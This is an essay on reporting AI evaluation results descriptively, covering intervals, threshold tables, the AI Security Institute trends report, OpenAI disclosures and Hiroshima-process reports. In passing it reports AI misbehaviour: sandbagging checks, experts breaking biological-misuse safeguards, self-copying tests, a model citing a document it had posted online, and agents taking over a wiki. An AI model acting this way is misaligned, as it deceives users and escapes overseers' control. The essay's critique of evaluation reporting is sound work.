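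Reporting how far a model is below a threshold as a percentage can mislead when a capability is growing fast. By mid-2025, the best models had a 50% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert about an hour. If the threshold were four hours, the models would be 75% below it but only two doublings away. At eight months per doubling, they would reach it in 16 months. Giving the distance in months is often more useful to people preparing safeguards, as long as the evaluator labels it an extrapolation.

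### Which limits does the result meet?

A conditional assessment compares the 3-in-300 result with several candidate limits. If a limit falls inside the result's 95% interval, the test is inconclusive for that limit.

| Candidate limit | Harmful answers it allows per 10,000 such requests | Does the result meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | No |
| 1% | 100 | Can't tell |
| 2% | 200 | Can't tell |
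| 3% | 300 | Yes |
| 5% | 500 | Yes |

The middle column helps a reader choose a limit, even one the evaluator disagrees with. A company that reviews every answer before anyone acts on it might accept 300 harmful ones, while a company that publishes the model's weights might not accept 10.

The table also shows where more testing would help. If another 600 trials produced harmful answers at the same rate, the total would be 9 in 900, with an interval from about 0.5% to 1.9%, which would meet the 2% limit. But if the model's true rate is exactly 1%, no amount of testing will reliably show whether it meets a 1% limit.

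An evaluator can imply a verdict through the choice of limits. A table would show only "yes" if its lowest limit were 3%, and only "no" if its highest were 0.1%. The evaluator should therefore include limits on both sides of the point where the answer changes, and say who has proposed each one. Adding a sentence that covers every limit is safer still: the result meets any limit above about 2.9%, fails any limit below about 0.2%, and is inconclusive for limits in between.

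### The AI Security Institute's trends report

The AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025, which covers more than 30 AI systems, is one of the best public examples of describing such systems without a verdict on their safety. The institute generally ran each task ten times per model, shows standard errors where it can and warns readers not to make too much of small differences. It says the report should not be read as a forecast and explains why its tests may underestimate what models can do. For example, two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one model raised its cybersecurity score by nearly 10 percentage points.

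The report doesn't name models or companies, and the institute withholds details of its most dangerous tests. Both choices suit a report on trends, but they leave it nearly useless for deciding whether to release a particular model. Many charts also plot the best result so far, a line that can never fall. These charts show how much the best results have improved but not how the typical model performs.

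The summary is less precise than the data. It says that AI models have "far surpassed" experts with doctorates on some specialised knowledge, by up to 60%. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, and the best model still missed roughly two questions in five. Similarly, "almost 90% higher" on troubleshooting means about 84% against the experts' 44%. Giving both scores would have been clearer and just as impressive.

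Other phrases are closer to verdicts:

- *"Significant progress" in safeguards.* Experts needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one model against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. But they succeeded both times, and the institute has found such an attack for every system it has tested. Whether seven hours is enough depends on who is attacking. The institute also makes clear that progress has been uneven.
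- *"Unlikely to succeed" at copying themselves in the real world.* Two models passed more than 60% of 11 simplified tasks, chosen from a set of 20. They were weaker at the later stages, which supports the institute's view, but "unlikely" is a prediction without a probability.
- *"Meaningful real-world assistance" in the laboratory.* The institute says that novices with access to an AI model can succeed at hard tasks, but doesn't say how many would have succeeded without it. It does give a proper comparison for a written task, where novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable laboratory protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

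The institute is more careful about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model that reasoned, unprompted, about sandbagging. If the transcripts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.1%. That bound covers only sandbagging that the monitor could detect, as the institute acknowledges.

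### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's September 2026 post on Astra, which placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, is mainly an assessment of capability. OpenAI follows good practice by stating a condition, that Astra needs the right tools and access. But it then writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", and both "many" and "well-protected" are judgements. A government applying a different threshold would need to know how many systems the testers tried, how they had protected them and how often Astra got in.

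Later that month OpenAI published six reports of models misbehaving, including one in which a model put a document online and then cited it as a source. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company said the cases were not a complete account and did not show how often misalignment occurs. This is a good example of stating what incident reports can't show.

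The same announcement contained a verdict. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI may well be right, but the six cases can't establish this because they don't show how often such misbehavior occurs. To judge the claim, readers would need the other evidence and the criterion for "well enough".

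### Reports under the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, asks organisations to describe how they manage AI risks. Since February 2025 the OECD has published their answers to a common set of questions. Organisations submitted 25 reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Most HAIP reports describe procedures instead of results. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 of them in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* and found that organisations wrote about safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen reports described the whole company, ten mixed company policies with particular models, and one concentrated on a single model, which made the reports hard to compare. Some of the vagueness came from the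 framework's questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has both weaknesses. It calls the company's testing "rigorous" and mentions that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o in 45 languages. These figures measure effort, but the section on identifying risks doesn't report how often the testers got the model to misbehave. It also divides risks into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by comparing them with defined thresholds, without stating how much risk OpenAI tolerates.

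The OECD (2025) added its own verdict when it published its analysis of the first reports, announcing that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems "more robust and secure". Yet the OECD says on the page where it publishes the reports that it does not review or verify them. A descriptive headline would have been that developers *report* taking such steps.

In May, the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire that may produce better answers. It has a simpler structure and different questions for organisations that build models and those that use them. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Clearer questions will make the answers easier to compare, but readers still won't get failure rates from questions about procedures.

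### What readers do with results and grades

The best way to test whether readers need a grade would be to show one group a result as raw numbers and another group the same result as a label such as "Good". Both groups would then decide whether to use the model for a task where mistakes have minor consequences and for one where they have serious ones. The label would be harmful if it made people give the same answer for both tasks.

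The evidence from AI reporting is less direct. Bogen and colleagues surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses, the largest group of them from researchers. About half knew of the Hiroshima framework but not in detail. The team concluded that companies choosing an AI supplier could use test results, known limitations and evidence of outside audits. This shows what information might help professionals, but not how the public would use it. Bogen and colleagues also cite interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participating organisations, which would themselves have been scored, objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

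When a report gives no overall verdict, readers sometimes supply one. Werner's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025) presented the trends report as showing that safeguards were falling behind. The institute had reported that both were improving, but it measured capabilities in test scores and safeguards in hours of expert effort, which can't be compared. Readers also repeat labels without the method behind them. Eurostat wrote that the EU had moved away from its goals on water and life on land. The headline of IISD's *Eurostat Report Shows EU's Regression on Biodiversity, Water SDGs* (2026) called this "regression" and left out the cut-off of 1% a year behind Eurostat's label.

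Grades are easier to repeat accurately, but they leave out more. The Future of Life Institute converts its letter grades for AI companies into numbers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. A company with an A for openness and an F for preventing catastrophe would tie with a company that earned a C in both if the two grades were simply averaged. A customer who cares mostly about openness and a government worried about catastrophe would need to see the separate grades.

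### Does description let developers avoid commitment?

Critics rightly object that a developer can publish hundreds of pages of results without saying which results would have stopped the release. A company that releases a model has already judged it acceptable, so leaving the verdict out of the report only hides the criterion. The developer should publish the decision along with the results, and say who made it and what limit they applied. An outside tester with no say in the release has no such decision to disclose.

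A developer can also commit to describing its models, for example by promising to run the same test on every new one and publish the result, whatever it is. OpenAI's new rules for reporting misbehaviour work somewhat like this, since an incident doesn't have to cause harm or form part of a pattern to qualify. But such a promise can fail, as a promise to pause can. The Standard reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI had also chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Outsiders therefore need enough access to notice what a developer leaves out.

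A purely descriptive system also gives careful companies little reward. Bogen and colleagues point out that when a company has better practices than its rivals, its reputation benefits little if readers can't see the difference, and that companies with gaps have a reason to resist comparison. Common tests and units would help with both problems without requiring agreement on a threshold.

### Can ordinary readers use it?

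Most people don't know how to interpret a 95% interval, so an expert who gives them one without explaining it hasn't informed them. Much of the difficulty comes from the wording. Readers can understand "About 1 answer in 100 was harmful, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 35" without knowing statistics. Bogen and colleagues suggest reports in layers, with a plain summary for general readers and technical annexes for specialists. The summary needs the most careful checking because most people will read it and because, as in the trends report, loaded words tend to appear there.

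Even after reading a clear summary, a parent may still ask whether a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old. A conditional assessment would be that it is safe if one harmful answer in 30 is acceptable, but most parents have never thought about such a limit and would reasonably like someone else to set it. A grade is more useful to them than a table, provided that it applies to use by 13-year-olds and comes from a body with the authority to choose the limit. The evaluator should still publish the counts so that a parent who wants a stricter limit can apply it.
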